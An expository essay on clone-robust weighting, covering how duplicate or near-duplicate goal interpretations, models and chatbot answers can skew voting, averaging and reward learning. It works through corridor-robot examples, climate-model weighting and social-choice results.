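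The proposed remedy is to make each company rank its own models. If the votes contradict that ranking, the models concerned all get the lowest of their scores. Suppose the person who lists R1 and R2 ranks R1 higher. If R1 scores better, it keeps its score. If R2 scores better, both get R1's score. Either way, the best score between them is the one R1 earned, so adding R2 doesn't raise it. A small advantage can remain because a copy also affects other models' scores, but it shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of votes per pair. For interpretations, a simpler precaution is to judge every entry on the same test cases, so that exact copies get identical scores.

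### Finding clone sets

A designer may want to find clones before deciding what to do about them. Exact clones are easy to find, as are sets of candidates that some minimum number of voters rank together. The task is harder if every voter may rank a few outsiders among the set's members. Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues, in *Identifying Imperfect Clones in Elections*, prove that deciding whether such a set of a given size exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves the problem quickly in all large cases.

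This is less of an obstacle for a list of interpretations than it sounds. Their search method needs at most m(q + 1)2^q guesses, where m is the number of candidates and q is the number of outsiders allowed. With 50 interpretations and two outsiders, that is at most 600 guesses. They also show that dividing a list into pairs of near-clones is easy, but that allowing groups of three makes the problem NP-complete. A faster method would still not settle whether M belongs with R or with F.

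These methods can also find copied voters. *Detecting Approximate Clones under Approval Voting* (Delemazure, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2026) studies elections in which voters approve or disapprove of each candidate. Voters and candidates can then swap roles, so that each voter becomes a candidate approved by the candidates it had approved. Clones in the swapped election are voters who voted alike. The researchers suggest using this to find hidden parties, for example among US Supreme Court judges.

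In the corridor, suppose an interpretation approves of a location if it gives that location a utility of 1. R1 and R2 both approve only of location 5, so they differ on no locations, while R1 and F1 differ on two. If an obstacle blocks movement between locations 3 and 4, R2 also approves of location 3, so it differs from R1 on one location. An agent could use these distances to find groups of similar interpretations even when the interpretations are the voters. But a clone-independent rule would still count every member of a group in full, so the agent would need another way to make the members share a weight.

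## Can similar interpretations be made to share their weight?

A designer could stop copies from adding influence by giving R1 and R2 one weight to share before any voting, bargaining or averaging. A weighted average and the weighted Nash solution both add up the weights of parties with the same preferences, so either method would then treat the pair like a single R. The designer still has to choose each interpretation's share, which could depend on its family, the length of its description or its distance from the others.

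### Families of interpretations

Statisticians face a similar problem when they average the predictions of many models. George (2010), in *Dilution Priors*, considers models that predict a quantity from some subset of the available measurements. Suppose there are 11 measurements, of which ten are nearly identical and one is unrelated to the rest. They form 2,048 subsets, but only four kinds really differ: those with no measurements, those with only the unrelated one, those with only nearly identical ones, and those with the unrelated one and at least one of the ten. If every subset is equally probable, the model that uses only the unrelated measurement has a probability of 1/2,048. George would give each kind a probability of 1/4 and divide that among its members. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), economists have similarly given equal probability to each theory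 instead of to each model.

We can apply the same arithmetic to interpretations. If the families are {R1, R2} and {F}, each family gets 1/2, so R1 and R2 get 1/4 each. If someone lists eight more versions of R, the ten versions get 1/20 each and F keeps 1/2.

But the result depends on where the designer draws the boundaries between families. In the table, each family gets half the weight, divided equally among its members.

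| Families | What the members share | Weight for location 4 | Weight for location 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {R1, R2} and {F1, F2} | The location they pick out | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {R1, R2, F2} and {F1} | The end of the corridor they refer to | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| {R1} and {R2, F1, F2} | Whether they use the sensor or movement | 1/3 | 2/3 |

All three groupings follow a sensible principle, but one produces a tie and the other two each favor a different location. A numerical threshold would not help much. Closeness is not transitive, so a threshold may not determine the families, and even when it does, a small change in distance can change the weights sharply. If interpretations no more than 0.1 apart form a family, R1 and R2 have a total weight of 1/2 when they are 0.1 apart and 2/3 when they are 0.11 apart.

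Copies can also shift weight within a family. Suppose R1 and R2 favour different sides of location 5 and someone adds an exact copy of R2. The family keeps its total of 1/2, but two thirds of that now supports R2's side. To prevent this, the designer has to put R2 and its copy in a smaller family inside the larger one, which means drawing another boundary.

Shared weights also need a rule that adds them up again. *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (2018) discusses a rule that keeps a measurement only if the models containing it have a total probability of at least 1/2. Suppose the data in George's example make it 90% probable that at least one of the ten similar measurements belongs in the model, without showing which. Each of the ten appears in about half of the relevant subsets, so each has a probability of about 45%, and the rule discards them all. My Favourite Theory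 did the same to Sophie's two forms of utilitarianism. George advises against using shared weights to compare two models directly, because their relative strength should not depend on whether someone is also considering a third.

Checking predictions may not reveal which families are right. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* describes a comparison between equal weights and two weightings that account for related models. All three predicted about equally well but gave very different probabilities that particular measurements belonged in the model. Interpretations of a goal are even harder to check, because the agent may never receive feedback on its choice.

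### Length of description

Another approach is to give shorter descriptions more weight. In algorithmic information theory, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff helped to found in the 1960s, a program of L bits has a weight of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight. No program may be the beginning of another, which ensures that the weights add up to at most 1.

If an interpretation has several programs, the agent could add up their weights or use only the shortest program. Suppose F has one program of 10 bits, while R has one of 10 bits and two of 11 bits. In units of 2^−10, F's total is 1 and R's is 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2. Adding up the weights gives R two thirds of the total, just because R has more programs. If only the shortest program counts, R and F get 1/2 each, and another program for R makes no difference unless it is shorter than 10 bits.

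An agent could prevent people from padding the list by adding up the weights of all possible programs for R, including those nobody has written down. But R would still gain if the language offered more ways to express it. For finite objects, such as a table of five utilities, the mathematician Leonid Levin proved in the 1970s that this total weight is at most a constant multiple of the shortest program's weight, where the constant depends on the language and not on the object. This limits the advantage, but even a factor of two could decide between R and F.

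Weighting by length does solve one problem that equal weights could not. A designer who favoured location 4 could list endless variants of F1 that switch to the right end if the corridor has more than n locations. Suppose this extra clause takes 20 bits, plus the bits needed to specify n. The weights of the codes for all possible values of n add up to at most 1, so all these variants together weigh at most 2^−20 as much as the plain F1, or about a millionth.

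Some ways of building models have a similar effect. George's example is a decision tree, which sorts cases by whether certain measurements exceed certain cut-offs. A random process can build one by choosing a measurement and then a cut-off for it. If a measurement has 1,024 possible cut-offs, each has a 1/1,024 chance of being chosen, just as naming one of them would take ten bits. Adding cut-offs divides the measurement's probability among more options without increasing it.

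The method has three weaknesses:

- **It depends on the language.** If "right-end sensor" is a basic term and "three steps from the left end" takes two more bits, R has four times F's weight. Changing from one general-purpose language to another changes every shortest length by at most a fixed number of bits, but for goals as simple as these, that number may be larger than the lengths themselves.
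- **It rewards searching.** No procedure can find the shortest program in every case, so the agent has to use the shortest one it knows. Someone who favours location 5 could increase R's weight by looking harder for short versions of R.
- **It doesn't discount near-clones that are equally simple.** If the robot might meet an obstacle, R1 and R2 are different interpretations. Each then keeps the full weight of its own shortest program, even if they agree almost everywhere.

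### Similarity

An agent can discount nearly identical interpretations, without drawing boundaries between them, by basing each interpretation's weight on its similarity to everything on the list. One simple rule scores similarity from 0 for unrelated interpretations to 1 for exact copies, and makes each weight inversely proportional to the interpretation's total similarity to all entries, including itself.

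Suppose R1 and R2 have similarity s and neither has any similarity to F. The totals are 1 + s for R1 and R2, and 1 for F, so the weights are in the ratio 1/(1 + s) : 1/(1 + s) : 1. The R pair's share is therefore

[2/(1 + s)] / [2/(1 + s) + 1] = 2/(3 + s).

| Similarity of R1 and R2 | Total share of R1 and R2 | Share of F |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
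| 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The share falls smoothly from two thirds to one half, so a small change in how we measure R2 no longer causes a jump.

Climate scientists use this rule because research groups often share code, which makes some climate models near-copies of others. In *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017) score each model on how well it matches observations, then divide that score by the model's total similarity to all models, including itself. They say that adding an identical copy of a model does not change the result.

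That is exactly true only if the copied model has no similarity to the others. Suppose the list is {R, M, F}, where M values locations 4 and 5 equally and has a similarity of 0.5 to both R and F. R and F each get 36% of the weight, and M gets 27%. If someone adds an exact copy of R, the two copies together get 43%, M gets 21%, and F gets 36%. The copy lowers M's weight by making M less distinctive, and this turns a tie between the locations into a win for location 5. The effect is limited because R's total weight can never exceed 60%, however many copies are added.

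Other simple rules do worse. The mathematician J. M. Steele suggested one, which George mentions, that weights each interpretation in proportion to the sum of its distances from all the others. With three equally distant models, each gets 1/3, and if two of them merge, the weights become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, as we would want. But this works only because just two different models remain. If R, F and an interpretation that favours location 3 are equally far apart, adding an exact copy of R raises R's share, counting the copy, from 1/3 to 2/5. The inverse-similarity rule would leave it at 1/3.

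### Berriaud and Wattenhofer's axioms

We can ask what any good rule should do, instead of testing rules one at a time. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, studied this for benchmarks, which combine an AI system's scores on many tasks. A benchmark with ten nearly identical tasks favours systems that are good at them. The tasks act as voters, as interpretations do when we use them to choose where the robot should stand, so the results bear on copied voters, which Tideman's criterion does not cover. Applying the results to interpretations is an inference, and requires a way to measure the distance between any two interpretations.

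They propose these axioms for a rule that divides a total weight of 1 among the items on any finite list:

- **Positivity:** every item gets some weight.
- **Symmetry:** if rearranging the items leaves all the distances between them unchanged, items that swap places get equal weights.
- **Clone fairness:** two items that are very close get nearly equal weights.
- **Individual continuity:** moving every item slightly changes each weight only slightly.
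- **Class continuity:** if someone replaces an item with a tight cluster of near-copies, the cluster's total weight is close to the item's old weight.

Class continuity is the closest of these to what we want for R1 and R2, but Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that it conflicts with clone fairness if symmetry also holds. Their example has four points, which we can call F, R1, R2 and R3. The three versions of R are close together and far from F.

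First, suppose R1, R2 and R3 are equally far from one another and from F. By symmetry, they have equal weights. As they move closer to one another, the list approaches {R, F}, where symmetry gives each point 1/2. By class continuity, the total weight of the three versions must then be close to 1/2, so each has a weight close to 1/6.

Now suppose R1 and R2 are much closer to each other than to R3. As R1 and R2 merge, the list approaches three points: F, R3 and the merged pair. R3 and the pair are equally far from F, so by symmetry they get equal weights. As R3 and the pair also approach each other, their combined weight approaches 1/2. R3's weight therefore approaches 1/4, and the weights of R1 and R2 approach 1/8 each.

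| Arrangement | R1 | R2 | R3 | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three versions equally far apart | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| R1 and R2 much closer to each other than to R3 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The two arrangements can be as close to each other as we like, yet R3's weight is near 1/6 in one and near 1/4 in the other. The second arrangement also violates clone fairness, because R3 has twice the weight of R1 no matter how close R1 and R3 are.

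Berriaud and Wattenhofer keep clone fairness and give up class continuity, partly because someone could otherwise design a near-copy that takes all the weight from the original. For interpretations, it seems better in most cases to keep class continuity and give up clone fairness. The three versions of R have a total weight of 1/2 in both rows, and if their utilities never differ by more than 0.01, moving weight among them changes no option's weighted average by more than 0.01. The division of weight within the cluster matters mainly under rules that treat entries separately, or when the distance measure leaves out a situation in which the versions differ sharply.

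### Locality and overlapping neighbourhoods

In place of class continuity, Berriaud and Wattenhofer require locality: adding a near-clone must leave the weights of all items beyond some distance α almost unchanged. They then construct a rule that satisfies locality and the other four axioms. It works as follows:

1. Draw a ball of radius r around each item.
2. Treat every point inside at least one ball as a voter.
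3. Let each voter divide one vote equally among the items whose balls contain it.
4. Give each item a weight equal to its share of all the votes.

A near-clone's ball covers almost the same points as the original's, so it adds few new voters and mostly divides the existing votes. Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that the rule satisfies the five axioms in Euclidean space of any dimension, with α equal to 2r. They also prove that the designer can average the weights over a range of radii instead of relying on a single value of r.

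Locality is weaker than it may sound, because it still allows copies of one interpretation to take weight from another. Place R, M and F on a line at 0, 0.5 and 1, with a radius of 0.3. R and F each have 34.4% of the weight and M has 31.3%. If someone adds an exact copy of R, the R pair's total rises to 35.4%, M falls to 30.2% and F stays the same, as locality requires. As the number of copies grows, R's total approaches 37.5%. This effect is much smaller than under the inverse-similarity rule, but it still breaks the tie between locations 4 and 5.

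Calculating the weights exactly could require measuring a separate region for every possible combination of overlapping balls, and the number of combinations doubles with each new item. Estimating them from random points is much easier. According to Berriaud and Wattenhofer's formula, about 360,000 points per item are enough to estimate all the weights on a list of four to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whatever the number of dimensions.

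### Choosing the distance

Berriaud and Wattenhofer let the user choose the distance, but their theorems cover only Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. They show that the construction can violate symmetry if we add up the absolute differences instead. The theorems also don't cover the largest difference in utility, which we used earlier to group M with R or F.

The designer must also decide which situations to compare. Suppose the list is {R, F1, F2}, and the similarity of two interpretations is the share of corridors in which they pick out the same location. F1 and F2 agree in a corridor with five locations but not in any longer one, and neither ever agrees with R. The inverse-similarity rule gives the following weights.

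| Corridors compared | Similarity of F1 and F2 | Total weight of F1 and F2 |
|---|---|---|
| Five locations | 1 | 0.50 |
| Five and six locations | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| Every length from five to 14 locations | 0.1 | 0.65 |

The robot is in the same five-location corridor each time, but location 4's advantage grows as the designer considers more corridors that the robot may never see.

The scale used to judge similarity also matters. *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance and independence* (Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of Knutti and colleagues' rule with a constant that sets how close two climate models must be to count as similar. No models count as similar if the constant is very small, and all of them do if it is very large. Either way, they get equal weights, so the rule has an effect only between these extremes.

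An agent can avoid choosing a distance by learning the weights from results. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) discusses stacking, a method that finds the weights with which a combination of models predicts best. Duplicates don't change the best combined prediction, because adding a copy of R creates no combination that R and F could not already produce. Stacking interpretations would require test cases in which people know the right behaviour and R and F disagree. Without such cases, the agent cannot tell which weights are better.

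The paper also advises replacing a long list of similar weak models with one continuous model that includes them all, rather than combining them. In the corridor, this model could cover all goals that give location 5 a utility of a and location 4 a utility of 1 − a, where a is between 0 and 1. But the agent then needs a probability distribution for a. If every value of a is equally probable, the average utility is 1/2 for both locations. If every value of a² is equally probable, location 5 averages 2/3, so the result now depends on how the continuum is measured instead of how the list is divided.

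### Near-duplicate answers in reward learning

The most developed application of shared weights to AI is in chatbot training. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025), the copied items are answers that people compare, so the answers are the candidates and the people are the voters, as when overseers rank interpretations.

The standard method assigns each answer a reward r and assumes that a person prefers answer x to answer y with probability

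e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y)).

It then finds the rewards that best fit the comparisons, with a small penalty for large rewards. When people have different tastes, no single set of rewards describes them all. Procaccia and colleagues show that the fitted rewards rank answers by their average win rate against everything on the list. This makes the method a form of Borda count, and duplicates change the list over which win rates are averaged.

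The counterexample has three answers, a, b and c, and three groups of people with different tastes. On average, a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time, and c beats a 55% of the time. The table shows the average win rates, with each answer counted as winning half the time against itself.

| Answer | Average win rate with a, b and c | Average win rate with an exact copy of c |
|---|---|---|
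| a | 53% | 51% |
| b | 50% | 54% |
| c | 47% | 48% |

Nobody has changed their mind, but b overtakes a because b does well against c, which now counts twice. Exact copies are easy to handle because a program can combine their data before fitting the rewards. Near-copies are harder and probably more common. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a language model can express the same answer in many slightly different versions, so the number of versions reflects how someone sampled the answers as well as what people prefer.

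Procaccia and colleagues' solution weights each answer by the size of its region, which is the share of the space of possible answers that is closer to it than to any other answer on the list. These regions form a Voronoi diagram. The method multiplies each comparison's importance by the weights of the two answers, so comparisons between answers from crowded parts of the space count for less. In 2010, George had proposed weighting statistical models by such regions.

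For example, suppose the possible answers fill a square with sides of length 1, and the list contains the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of (1, 1) at (0.9, 1) gives these weights:

| Answer | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | Not listed | 0.395 |

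The pair's total rises only from 0.375 to 0.42, and the change shrinks as the near-copy moves closer to the original. Procaccia and colleagues prove that a close enough near-copy changes the fitted rewards as little as we like. The proof assumes that people give similar answers similar rewards, and that there are enough comparisons to know the true win rate for every pair of answers.

### The Paris experiment

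To test the method, Procaccia and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. The same model simulated three types of annotator, who compared the descriptions.

| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

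They collected 1,000 comparisons, then another 1,000 with a fourth topic, restaurants, which is a near-copy of food. For both the standard and the weighted method, they trained small neural networks to predict the rewards and averaged the results of 20 runs.

With the standard method, romance had the highest reward in the original data, but art had the highest once restaurants were included. The weighted method gave each topic about the same reward in both cases, and this held for two different choices of the space of possible answers.

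If we assume that the annotators always followed their interests, we can see why the standard method switched. Art would beat food 70% of the time, while romance would beat food only 40% of the time. Listing food twice therefore raises art's average win rate from 50% to 55% and lowers romance's from 53% to 50%.

Procaccia and colleagues designed the experiment to show that the problem can occur, and they note that it does not show how often. Ordinary descriptions of Paris might mix the topics, and real annotators might disagree less neatly. Each description also appeared in only one comparison, so the experiment tested the method outside the theorem's conditions.

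### Weights that jump

Berriaud and Wattenhofer object that Voronoi weights change suddenly when two items become exact copies. In the square, adding a near-copy at (1 − d, 1) leaves the original corner with a weight of d/4. As d shrinks, this weight approaches 0 and the near-copy gets almost all of the pair's weight. But if d is exactly 0, each has 0.1875. Near-copies can therefore have very different weights, which violates clone fairness.

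This is the other side of the conflict in the four-point example. Voronoi weights nearly preserve a cluster's total weight but divide it unfairly, while Berriaud and Wattenhofer's rule divides it fairly but lets the total change if other items are nearby. The jump in weight doesn't contradict Procaccia and colleagues' theorem, because near-copies get nearly the same reward whichever of them has the weight. The jump would matter if an interpretation's near-copy contained a harmful exception that barely affected the distance between them. A person could then shift the weight from a good interpretation to a bad one by listing the bad one beside it.

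Voronoi weights also depend on the boundaries of the space. With R, M and F again at 0, 0.5 and 1, R and F each get 25% of the weight if the space runs from 0 to 1. If it runs from 0 to 2, R gets 12.5% and F gets 62.5%, because F is the nearest interpretation to everything beyond 0.75. A designer could favour F this way without adding anything to the list. Halpern and colleagues say more generally that the method reduces the need to remove duplicates, but that someone still has to choose the space and decide which answers count as close.

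They also discuss maximal lotteries, which don't require a measure of distance between candidates. A maximal lottery chooses a candidate at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery would beat it on average in head-to-head votes. Adding exact copies of a candidate doesn't affect the result, but adding near-copies can, however close they are.

### When agreement is evidence

All these methods treat a second description of R as adding no new information. This is right if the second description only rewords the first. But if two independent methods for interpreting the goal both lead to R, their agreement is a reason to believe R, and making the two descriptions share a weight discards that evidence.

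Suppose R and F are equally probable at first and each method finds the right interpretation 60% of the time. If the methods' errors are independent, each method that selects R multiplies the odds of R by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. After ten methods select R, its probability is 98%.

The evidence can be even stronger if there are many possible mistakes. Suppose each method finds the right interpretation only 30% of the time and has a 10% chance of selecting each of seven wrong ones. Each method that selects R then triples R's odds against any particular rival, even though every method is usually wrong.

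But even a small chance of a shared bias can destroy this evidence. The last column of the table assumes a 10% chance that some common influence makes every method select R, whether or not R is right. Such an influence is realistic, because reward models trained from different starting points still shared some flaws.

| Number of methods, all selecting R | Probability of R if errors are independent | Probability of R with a 10% chance of shared bias |
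|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 58% |
| 2 | 69% | 63% |
| 3 | 77% | 65% |
| 5 | 88% | 61% |
| 10 | 98% | 51% |

If the methods might share a bias, their unanimous agreement is the strongest evidence when there are three of them and weakens as more are added. Ten fallible methods would rarely all agree by chance, so unanimity suggests that something other than the truth is making them agree. A single dissenter can make the majority more credible because it rules out a bias that affects every method. If nine methods select R and one selects F, the probability of R is 96%.

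Climate scientists disagree about how to weight models that agree with each other. Brunner and colleagues give less weight to similar models, but mention other approaches that treat similarity as a sign of robustness and give more weight to models near the average. Climate Extremes' *How to avoid overconfidence in climate model ensembles* explains that whether agreement is a sign of robustness depends on how independent the models are. Knutti and colleagues acknowledge that their rule could unfairly penalise two independent models that became more alike because both came closer to reality.

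### Telling copies from independent agreement

The most direct evidence that interpretations are related is a record of where each one came from. Brunner and colleagues used climate models' known "family tree" of shared code to check their measure of similarity. The measure compared 33 models by their average patterns of temperature and air pressure, including shared biases, and correctly grouped models known to be related. For interpretations, the record would include which person or program proposed each one, which base model and data the proposer used, and whether the proposer had seen the other proposals.

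A designer can also use known copies to decide what counts as close. Climate scientists often run one model several times from slightly different starting conditions. Brunner and colleagues used the distances between these runs to set the scale of their similarity measure. A designer could similarly run one interpretation method several times with different random seeds. If two supposedly independent methods produce results as close as those repeated runs, their agreement is suspect. It shouldn't be rejected automatically, though, since two good methods could both have found the right answer.

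Shared mistakes are more informative than shared successes. Suppose people know which of ten locations is right in some test corridors, and two methods both choose wrongly. If their errors were random, they would choose the same wrong location one time in nine. A much higher rate suggests a common origin or a shared tendency, such as relying on the sensor. Either would make the methods' agreement weaker evidence, so the designer doesn't need to know whether any copying occurred.

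A designer can also experiment on the methods by changing their sources. If two methods select R because of the same sentence in the designer's notes, removing that sentence should change both results. If one method relies on the notes and the other on records of how people used the corridor, changing one source should not affect the result of the method that relies on the other.

The climate studies provide only weak evidence that discounting copies improves predictions. Brunner and colleagues tested their weights by treating models from an earlier generation as if they were the real climate, and found an average improvement of about 17% over equal weights. But they also gave more weight to accurate models, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from discounting copies. Knutti and colleagues found that changing the strength of the discount hardly affected their results.

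These tests suggest that the designer could measure s in the inverse-similarity rule by how often two methods make the same mistakes, instead of by how alike their interpretations are. If one method selects F and two select R, R's weight is 2/(3 + s). R gets 1/2 if the two methods that select it are copies of each other (s = 1), and 2/3 if their errors are unrelated (s = 0). Even with unrelated errors, 2/3 equals the probability of R only if each method finds the right interpretation two thirds of the time. If each is right 60% of the time, the probability is 60%, because one of the two votes for R cancels the vote for F.
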